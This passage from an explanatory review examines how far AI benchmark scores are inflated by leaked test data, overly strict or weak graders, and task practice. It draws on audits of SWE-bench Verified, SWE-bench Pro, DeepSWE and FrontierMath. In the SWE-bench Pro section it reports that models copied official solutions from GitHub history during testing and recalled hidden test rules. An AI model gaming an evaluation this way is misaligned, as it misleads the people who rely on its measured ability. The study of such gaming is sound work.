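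The formula for leaked answers supports this reading. With the 30% leak from the earlier example, a model that can solve 95% of the test without leaked answers gains only 1.2 points, too little for a test with 1,205 questions to detect reliably. GSM1k therefore shows that the leading models' scores were about right, but their training data could still have included leaked answers.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) altered old problems instead of writing new ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, filled each template with 50 different combinations of names and numbers, and tested 25 models on the resulting variants. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the centre of the scores on the variants. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8b and larger for models such as Gemma2-9B and Phi-3.5. Changing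 the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the results as a sign that the models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. They also report drops of up to 65% after adding an irrelevant but plausible-looking clause to a problem. Because the extra clause makes the problem harder, those drops show how easily models are distracted and cannot be used to estimate how much benchmark scores are inflated.

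The main result has not held up well. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the experiment on 20 of the models, all with open weights, without treating 50 variants of one problem as 50 independent problems. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to avoid this, and correcting for the size of the numbers removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the effect was not significant under any of four other prompt formats, two of which asked for a short program instead of a worked answer.

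A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real. A score of 80% on 100 original problems has a standard error of 4 points, so moderate inflation could easily go unnoticed. The small number of originals also makes the count of 21 out of 25 weaker evidence, because all the models answered the same 100 problems. If those problems happened to be a little easier than their variants, nearly every model would show a drop.

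### Practice for the test

A score can be inflated even if no question has leaked. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) distinguishes contamination from "biased overtraining", in which a model has practised heavily on the same kind of task. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) study this kind of practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* and do not regard it as misconduct. Developers have good reason to include multiple-choice questions or word problems in the training data if users will ask them. But two equally able models can then score differently because one has had more practice.

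This group proposes giving every model the same practice before the test, by fine-tuning each on the same task data. Before this adjustment, newer models seemed to achieve higher accuracy on MMLU than older ones for the same amount of computing power. After it, old and new models follow the same scaling law, according to a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where the group works. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that the adjustment removes most cases of "emergence", the sudden appearance of an ability once models reach a certain size. On MMLU, accuracy starts to rise at much smaller sizes, presumably because small models had the knowledge but had not learned the test format.

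Benchmarks meant to measure similar skills often rank models differently. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 models the same training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them, and the rankings became more similar. Within a single family of models, rankings that had strongly disagreed now agreed almost perfectly. After this training, a single number per model was almost enough to predict its score on every benchmark.

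Equal practice requires suitable practice material, which does not always exist. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) notes that the training questions supplied with MMLU focus on reading comprehension, while the test is about general knowledge. On reasoning tasks, the same model can score quite differently depending on which dataset it practised on. The paper therefore proposes a version of equal practice that uses reinforcement learning and needs no training set.

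The cleanest way to measure either effect would be to train two copies of a model and add the test questions, or the practice material, to the data of only one. Some studies come close to this for practice. *Task Contamination* (2023) compared the LLaMA model with Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, and searched their training data for examples of the test tasks. Both had improved on tasks with more than one example in the data. The comparison is loose, because learning to follow instructions can help on any task. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used a more controlled method. A small classifier scored web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, and the model trained only on the top-scoring documents, which by default made up 10% of the text. This improved the model and required no copy of the test itself.

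Developers may fit their methods to a benchmark without intending to. Bean and colleagues note that when a whole field tries to improve on one benchmark, it keeps the methods that suit that benchmark.

Re-tests such as GSM1k cannot detect inflation that comes from practising one type of problem. A model that has practised thousands of school word problems will do well on both old and new ones, so its score will barely drop. That score accurately reflects its skill at school word problems, but it may be far too high if people read it as a measure of general mathematical reasoning.

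### Re-tests in 2025 and 2026

Coding problems are easier to re-test with because many have a publication date. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, which *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) cites as examples of regularly updated tests, collect recently released questions and programming problems. Researchers can compare a model's score on problems published before its training data end with its score on later ones. The later problems may be harder, so the comparison works best with several models. Suppose one model's data end in January and another's in June. If leaked problems had raised the scores, the first model's score should fall in January and the second's in June, whereas harder problems should lower both scores at the same time. *Uncheatable Eval* applies the same idea to text by measuring how well models predict newly published writing.

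DeepSWE, a coding test from the company Datacurve, avoids leaks in another way. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Datacurve's staff or contractors wrote its 113 tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the software projects. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, which scores 39% on the older SWE-Bench Pro, scored 0% on DeepSWE, while GPT-5.5 scored 70%. VentureBeat suggested that some mid-tier models had scored too high on older tests whose tasks had leaked. But DeepSWE is also harder, and a weak model can drop to zero on a harder test without any leak. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) describes the same ambiguity in the results of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, whose scores often fall when a new, harder benchmark comes out.

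DeepSWE was itself re-tested within months. Its successor, MaxxBench, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks, for example by demanding lowercase filenames, and updates the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) ran two recent models on both versions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

These drops are larger than any in GSM1k, and they occur in strong models. They are also uncertain, because with 89 tasks each drop has a standard error of up to 6 or 7 points, though a task-by-task comparison would reduce that. An extra requirement can also make a task harder, and measuring by how much would require testing a model with no exposure to DeepSWE. For leaked answers to explain all of Kimi's drop, the model would have to recall solutions to about half of the tasks that it could not otherwise solve.

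Other evidence in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* makes it plausible that Kimi-K3.1-Pro recalls some test material. Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, grades solutions with hidden tests. One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and its instructions don't specify vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list those instructions, its answer included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. When it solved tasks normally, its output included possible hidden rules on 9 of 63, compared with 1 for its predecessor. An automatic judge made these counts, and some of the rules may be good guesses rather than recall.

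Benchmark questions can also leak into a model's training before a developer adapts it to any task. In the same paper, researchers gave four base models (models that have learned only to continue text) a few solved examples and one test question, and let them keep writing after the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then produced the next HumanEval problems in order, with solutions and a typing error from the original. It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval and 80.1% of the GSM8K test questions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% and 0.8%. When the researchers counted every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it went from first to last of the four. This drop is an upper limit on how much the detected leaks inflated ERNIE's average, because it could presumably have solved many of those questions anyway. Its adjusted HumanEval score of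 3.7% is therefore almost useless as a measure of how well it can program.

### Why some drops are large and others small

Much of the disagreement between these experiments arises because the new questions didn't match the old ones in difficulty. The drops on ImageNet and GSM-Symbolic both shrank when later researchers corrected for this, and GSM1k, which had the most careful checks, showed little inflation in frontier models' scores. A large drop without such checks is therefore weak evidence that old scores overstate capability.

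Training data free of test questions are a less convincing explanation for the small drops. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched DCLM-baseline, a large public collection of web text for training, and found 27.7% of the questions in MMLU and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a science exam. Leading models also show signs of having seen test questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid parts of test questions and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to fill them in. All three succeeded far more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated questions.

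Exposure to test questions adds little to the score of a model that can solve them anyway. When the best models score near the maximum on a test, their scores therefore mostly reflect ability, and inflation is a problem for weaker models, as it was on GSM1k. On a newer and harder test, the best models still fail many tasks, so recall can raise their scores more. This could explain why the drops were small for leading models on school mathematics in 2024 but large for two strong models on coding in 2026. It would also mean that inflation has moved to harder tests as models improved. The evidence is thin, because the 2026 comparison covers only two models, neither of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the coding tasks differ from school mathematics in many other ways.

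Models can keep the same ranking even when their scores are inflated. On ImageNet, every model lost a similar amount, so a buyer who wanted the best classifier could still trust the order, but not the 82.9% score. The order can change when one model has been exposed to far more of the test than its rivals, as ERNIE's fall from first to last shows. Even so, the order is usually more reliable than the score, which is consistent with Xiao and Cheng's simulations.

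A perfectly matched re-test would still miss what the old test missed, because the new questions have the same format and the same kind of grader. It can show that a coding score of 60% holds up on new tasks of that type, but not that the model can resolve 60% of the problems in a real software project. One reason is that an automatic grader can pass fixes that a project's maintainers would reject. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had maintainers review AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic grader, and they would have turned many of them down. METR does not see this as a fundamental limit on the models' capability, since better prompting or feedback from people might bring more of the fixes up to standard.

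## Audits of tasks and graders

Experts have to audit a benchmark to find out whether its questions and answer key are sound, because a re-test with new questions can reveal memorised answers but not flaws in the old questions or key. The experts answer each question, compare their answer with the stored one, and assess whether the grader would accept every correct answer and reject every wrong one. For a coding task, this can mean reading an unfamiliar project, the bug description, the official fix and the tests, then judging whether a different fix would also have been correct.

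Because this takes so long, auditors often check only the tasks that strong models fail. Tasks whose graders reject correct answers are concentrated among these failures, so auditors find many faults with little work. But the share of faulty tasks among the failures can be much higher than the share in the whole benchmark. In the earlier example, where the answer key was wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, faulty questions caused more than half of the best model's failures but made up only 5% of the benchmark.

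An audit that samples only failed tasks misses tests that are too lenient, because those tests accept wrong answers. It therefore gives only a minimum for the share of faulty tasks, which is the number found divided by the number of tasks in the whole benchmark. Estimating the actual share requires checking every task or a random sample of them.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two AI judges read the description and tests of each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and flagged a task if both judges thought its tests would reject some reasonable repairs. They flagged 23% of all tasks, and the rate was higher for harder tasks. It was 85% for tasks that none of the 30 best submissions had solved, and 5% for tasks that at least 90% of the submissions had solved.

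### From SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is built from real repairs to 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model receives an issue, which is a problem report on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the project's code from before the repair. It then writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The patch must pass two groups of tests that the model never sees. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass after the official repair. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the repair, and check that the patch has broken nothing else.

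Developers wrote the tests to accompany the official repair and confirm that it works, so the tests may check details that another good repair would lack. For example, one issue describes a function in the scikit-learn library that ignores a setting called "copy". But the hidden test requires a deprecation warning whose exact wording the project's developers settled on in a discussion the model cannot read.

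OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers checked 1,699 randomly chosen tasks for such problems. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague its description was and how unfair its tests were. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3 on either scale or reported another major problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. Developers flagged 61.1% of tasks for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench then chose 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks, keeping as many of the longest tasks as they could, and released them as SWE-bench Verified.

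At least one of three reviewers doubted 68.3% of the sampled tasks. Because the sample was random, that figure applies to SWE-bench as a whole, but it is larger than the share of tasks with real faults. If each reviewer independently objects to 10% of sound tasks, a rule that discards any task with an objection will discard 27% of the sound ones. OpenAI called its filter probably overzealous, but accepted losing sound tasks to be more confident in those it kept.

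The best score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rose from 16% on SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The rise came partly from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as expected when impossible tasks are removed. The original benchmark had therefore understated what models could do. OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests of how dangerous a model's autonomous abilities might become, and in such a test underestimating a model is a more serious error than overestimating it.

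### The audit of 138 failed tasks

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit to determine whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. The audit covered the 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team re-checked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible for any solver.

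In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests require specific details of how the repair is written. One task is to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of code, read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a good repair that gives its function another name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests check behaviour that the description does not specify. For example, the official repair to a function in the mathematics library SymPy fixed three reported problems, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. The other seven tasks have miscellaneous faults.

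The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified, and this is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* applied the audit's 59.4% fault rate to the whole benchmark, which would mean 297 faulty tasks. That is implausible, because if 297 tasks rejected correct solutions, a model without leaked answers could hardly have scored more than 41%, and the best models at the time scored twice that.

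Aggarwal and Hu found that 5% of the tasks that nearly every top submission solves are faulty. If the same rate holds for the 362 unaudited tasks, roughly 100 tasks in total, or 20%, are faulty, which is close to their own figure of 23%. When tested on tasks with a known answer, their judges flagged 89% of the overspecified tasks and only 4% of the sound ones. But many of those tasks were clear cases on which all the human reviewers had agreed, so the judges may do worse on borderline ones.

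An earlier Epoch AI report, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), gave a much lower estimate of the error rate, between 5% and 10%. Brand and Denain found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions had solved, checked 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. They then applied that rate to the remaining unsolved tasks and, for the upper figure, to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved.

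The two audits disagree even about the hardest tasks, since 14 of 40 is 35%, far below 59.4%. So large a gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The choice of tasks doesn't explain it either, because Brand and Denain looked at a smaller and harder part of the benchmark, where faults should be more common. The reviewers presumably had different standards. They had to judge, for example, whether a competent developer should have guessed a function's name from the surrounding code. Brand and Denain say that relying more on each project's conventions would bring their estimate closer to 5%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the unexplained label "Flawed" next to the old estimate of 5–10%.

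### What the memory probes prove

A second reason for OpenAI to distrust the benchmark was that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 noted in its written reasoning that the web framework Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

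To look for more such cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's identifier, description, official fix and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details, and it could change its approach after each reply and write the opening words of the other model's answer. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples it published.

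All three models produced details of some tasks. When given a fragment of an issue about Django's login code, GPT-5.2 supplied the official repair, including a password check that the fragment did not mention. Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave a task's subject and the corrected line of code from the task's identifier alone. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word. The official repair for that task deleted the comment, so the quotation shows that Claude had seen Astropy's code but not necessarily the repair.

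The probes are good evidence that these models' training data contained material from the benchmark or from the projects behind it. Filtering out copies of SWE-bench would not have prevented this, because the current version of Django contains its past repairs, which are the answers to many of the benchmark's tasks.

But the probes do not measure how widespread the leak is. OpenAI published striking examples but no count of affected tasks for each model. GPT-5 also had the answers when it searched for the worst cases, whereas a model working on a task gets no such prompting. A model that can recite a repair might also have been able to write it without having seen it.

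The 31 nearly impossible tasks give a better idea of the effect on scores. They make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so if GPT-5.2 solved all of them from memory, its memory of these tasks added 6.2 points to its score. The total effect could be lower, because some of the 31 solutions may have been good guesses, or higher, because memory may also have helped on ordinary tasks. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure during training. That is plausible for the last few points, but the audit did not test it directly.

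### Strict tests and leaked answers

Faulty tests of the kind OpenAI found lower a model's score, while leaked answers raise it. Suppose a model can write a correct repair for 90% of tasks, but the tests for 82 of the 500 tasks reject every repair except the official one. Without leaks, the model scores 0.90 × 0.836 = 75.2%. If it has memorized enough of the official repairs to pass half of the faulty tasks, it gains 8.2 points and scores 83.4%, which is still below its real ability. Removing the leak without fixing the tests would return the score to 75.2%, further from the model's real ability of 90%.

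The two faults also make each other worse. Memorizing the official fix helps little on fair tasks that a strong model could solve anyway, but it may be the only reliable way to pass an overly strict test. As models improve and the fair tasks no longer distinguish them, their ranking depends more on which ones have memorized the official fixes.

In a Hacker News comment, a co-creator of SWE-bench later put the top score on SWE-bench Verified at 93.9% and congratulated Anthropic on it. If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible without leaked answers, no model could score above 83.6% without using them. To reach 93.9%, the leading model must have passed at least 50 of the faulty tasks. It may have remembered leaked answers, but models can also guess the expected name or message from a project's conventions, and "extremely difficult" tasks are not all impossible. The 30 best submissions solved an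 average of 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged.

Aggarwal and Hu also tried to measure how many points submissions lost because of the strict tests. They had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the flagged tests without the unstated requirements, then regraded 2,186 failed patches. With the looser tests, 61% of the patches passed, which would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of the 30 submissions and raise scores by up to 12 percentage points. Some of those patches may be wrong and pass only because the new tests check less. When the researchers forced Claude to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed those tests also passed.

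Tests can also be too weak. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a project that added tests to SWE-bench Verified and regraded the 30 leading submissions. The added tests rejected about 20% of the patches that had passed, and every submission changed rank. For a submission that scores 80%, stricter tests would remove about 16 points, while fairer tests would restore at most 12. These errors could largely cancel out, leaving the total score nearly right even though the grader was wrong on more than a quarter of the tasks.

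### Patches that maintainers would reject

METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

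The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and METR did not tell them who had written which patch. They approved only 68% of these. To correct for the maintainers' strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a rate of 34% becomes a corrected score of 50%.

After this correction, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 points below the automatic ones (standard error 2.7 points). About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not solve the reported problem. Strictly speaking, only the last two groups are grader errors, since the tests were never meant to judge style.

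The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work. But it also favors them, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests. METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic scores. This result is weak because the standard error is 5.5 points, and when METR counted only models that led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1.

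The maintainers in METR's study looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because the two studies counted different things. OpenAI looked at tasks that o3 kept failing and counted those whose tests could reject a correct repair. METR counted tasks where the tests had rejected a correct repair among a few actual patches, and many patches fail because they are wrong. METR's sample is also small, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

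### SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, built SWE-bench Pro as a harder successor. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 actively maintained projects. The official repairs often change several files, and each task includes a written list of requirements so models don't have to guess what the tests expect. When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI had probed models for memorized tasks and found fewer and milder leaks from SWE-bench Pro than from Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete SWE-bench Pro repair.

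Within a day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with Claude's help, and urged researchers not to switch. The most common fault was that the tests barely checked the requested feature. One task is to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. In another task, the tests preserve a bug from the original project. They require "is not one of" to be false for a value that is not on the list, so a correct solution fails.

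The best score on the 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter examined the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task inside the project's code and a researcher made the final decision, which classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

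Unlike the 59.4% from February, these percentages refer to the whole benchmark, because the filter screened all 731 tasks. They could still be too low, since no engineer checked the 445 tasks that the filter passed. They could also be slightly too high, because the engineers knew they were reviewing suspect tasks, although OpenAI asked them to form their own view before reading the filter's analysis.

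Other audits support a figure of this size. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 35% of the tasks for overly strict tests alone. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision led by Scale AI, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%. That share is higher because it includes 247 tasks with defects in the grading software, such as test runs that covered the whole project when only a few tests mattered. The faults OpenAI looked for (unstated requirements, contradictions and weak tests) account for 190 tasks, or 26% of the 731. Human review remained necessary, since engineers found no real fault in 45 of the 200 tasks that AI-assisted audits flagged in one round of the revision.

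If 30% of the tasks rejected correct solutions, a model with no other help could score at most 70%, yet the best score was 80.3%. Some of the broken tasks have weak tests that accept incorrect solutions. Models also copied answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June, after finding that some models took the official solution from a project's change history. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model copied official solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 are almost 16% of the benchmark. Unlike contamination, this kind of inflation doesn't require the model to have seen the answer in training, because the model looks it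 up during the test.

The rise from 23.3% to 80.3% therefore combines real progress with copied answers and grader mistakes, and none of the audits fully separates them. Real progress was probably a large part, since Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the revised benchmark's 642 tasks with internet access blocked. The revised descriptions give a model more information than the old ones, and blocking the internet does not erase what it learned in training. Still, most of the remaining failures on the old version seem to have come from flaws in the tasks.

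### Why the gap between Verified and Pro does not measure leakage

Most models scored lower on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified when Pro was new, but the gap does not show how much leaks had inflated the older score, because the two benchmarks differ in many other ways. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, describes Pro as more difficult and notes that it covers four programming languages, while Verified covers only Python. A model that had never seen either benchmark would probably do worse on Pro.

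The faulty tasks alone could also produce a gap. Suppose a model has memorised nothing and writes correct repairs for 90% of the tasks on both benchmarks. If 16.4% of the tasks on Verified and 30% of those on Pro reject all correct repairs, the model scores 75% on Verified and 63% on Pro, a gap of 12 points without any leak. Measuring the leak would take a matched re-test like GSM1k.

### OpenAI's interest in the result

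OpenAI sells models that compete on these benchmarks, and it ran and interpreted both audits itself. In February it examined the tasks that its o3 model had failed, so deleting the faulty ones would have raised o3's score more than the score of a rival model that had failed different tasks. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI had a strategic motive for retiring SWE-bench Verified, since contamination can inflate competitors' scores.

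OpenAI also had something to gain from discrediting SWE-bench Pro, because its coding agent Codex did badly on it. In Artificial Analysis's index, Codex running GPT-5.5 scored 31 points on SWE-bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76 points, and it overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

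This is a reason to want outside confirmation, and the main findings have some. Artificial Analysis acted weeks before OpenAI's second audit, and Scale AI's revision and Aggarwal and Hu's judges found faults on a similar scale. OpenAI also had to retract advice it had given less than five months earlier. The memory probes have less support because OpenAI chose the examples and nobody else appears to have repeated the probes.

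An audit in *TestJack* (2026) found incomplete descriptions in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks, even though DeepSWE's makers wrote the tasks from scratch. The audit counts a requirement as ambiguous if the description does not state it and most models that pass the task ignore it. An incomplete description does not always cause a wrong grade. In one of the 29 tasks, the official tests give the same result under both readings of the description.

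### MMLU and FrontierMath

Auditors have found similar faults in benchmarks with much simpler graders. A 2024 audit by Gema and co-authors found error rates of 6.49% for MMLU overall and 57% in its virology sample, the two figures that San Joaquin and colleagues cite. The virology figure does not apply to the whole of MMLU, just as 59.4% does not apply to the whole of SWE-bench Verified. The overall rate, however, understates the errors for anyone who uses only the virology questions, for example to judge what a model knows about dangerous viruses.

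Even a random sample can underestimate a benchmark's error rate, as happened with FrontierMath, a collection of original problems that take mathematicians hours or days. Before introducing the benchmark, Epoch AI ordered second reviews of a random selection of problems, and Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that about 1 in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, a review with AI assistance flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The final figure, from June, was 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Of the 350 problems, Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12.

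Part of the difference may come from problems Epoch AI added after 2024. But the newest and hardest group, Tier 4, was no worse than the rest, with errors in 19 of 50 problems. More likely, the first reviewers missed many errors. A random sample makes the checked problems typical, but it doesn't help reviewers spot errors, and few mathematicians can re-derive a research-level answer in the time a review allows. AI models may now be better at finding these errors than a hurried expert, which would also explain why so many audits date from 2026.

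Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that correcting FrontierMath raised models' scores across the board but left their order similar. The leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 87% on the easier tiers and 88% on Tier 4. On the old Tier 4, a perfect mathematician could have scored only 58% if every error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong. OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has access to part of it that other developers lack, which raises a separate doubt about its own models' scores. The old version mostly understated the mathematical ability of other developers' models.

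## What leaderboards and developers' reports show

Leaderboards and developers' reports cover hundreds of benchmarks, so they can show how many tests still distinguish between the best models and which results developers choose to publish. An audit takes experts months and covers one benchmark, but it is a more reliable record, because leaderboards and reports depend on each developer's choice of tests, model and software.

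### How many benchmarks still separate the best models

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had a reasonably up-to-date leaderboard, then added others from the research literature. This gave 60 text-only benchmarks between 1 and 114 months old. A team of 23 researchers recorded the top five models' scores on each benchmark, along with properties such as its age and size.

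From these scores, Akhtar and colleagues calculated a saturation index:

index = exp(−R²),

where R is the gap between the first and fifth models, divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is 1 if all five models tie, and it approaches 0 as the gap grows larger than chance could explain. A value of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation and a value of at least 0.9 as very high. By this measure 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, and 14 of those were in the very high category.

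On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, the top five models' scores spanned 11.4 points, and the index was 0.22.

The paper defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models are hard to tell apart and their scores are close to the ceiling, but the formula measures only the first condition. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues describe as stagnation. The figure of 29 therefore includes every benchmark that poorly separates the top five models, whatever the reason, and fewer meet the full definition.

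### A setting that flips the verdict

Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of questions instead of the full number, so a test with 500 questions counts as if it had about 22. They do this because benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. If they used the full number, the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and would look unsaturated even if their top scores were very close.

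Suppose the best model scores 92% on 500 questions and the fifth-best scores 90%. The standard error of the gap is √((0.92 × 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.10)/500), or 1.8 points, so R is 1.11 and the index is 0.29, which is low saturation. With the same scores on 22 questions, the standard error is 8.6 points, R is 0.23 and the index is 0.95, which is very high saturation.

Neither verdict agrees well with an ordinary significance test. A gap of 1.1 standard errors is far below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the two models are statistically indistinguishable and "low saturation" is misleading. The square root can also cause the opposite mistake. The top five models on LiveCodeBench are 3.9 points apart on 1,000 problems, a significant gap of 2.9 standard errors by the ordinary formula, yet the paper's index of 0.77 puts the benchmark in the high saturation category. On a test with 10,000 questions, the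 index can indicate high saturation even when the gap is almost six ordinary standard errors.

There is still a case for shrinking the sample. The first and fifth models are chosen by their scores, so some gap will appear even if all five are equally good. If their errors are independent, the gap will average about 1.6 standard errors, which gives an index of only 0.07 when calculated with the full number of questions. Such an index would hardly ever detect saturation. Using the square root of the number of questions corrects for this, but only crudely, and it corrects large tests far more than small ones.

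To check how much the setting matters, Akhtar and colleagues switched from the square root of the number of questions to the full number. Only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category, out of five. When they used the top three models instead of the top five, 48.3% stayed in the same category. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 in both cases.

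With the full number of questions, three of the five cases worked out in the paper's appendix move beyond a neighbouring category, although the paper says most benchmarks did not. MATH-500 drops from very high to low, LiveCodeBench from high to very low, and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from moderate to very low. The study is therefore good evidence that MATH-500 is more saturated than Humanity's Last Exam, but its claim that nearly half of all benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on one setting.

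The underlying data also contain at least one error. The paper lists 564 questions for GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark, while Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* gives 198. The error is harmless here because correcting it raises the index from 0.80 to 0.88, and both values count as high.

### Age and private test sets

According to the paper's abstract, saturation becomes more common as benchmarks age. Of the benchmarks released within the past 24 months, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. This difference is not statistically significant, and if the paper's three age groups are about equal in size, it amounts to two or three benchmarks.

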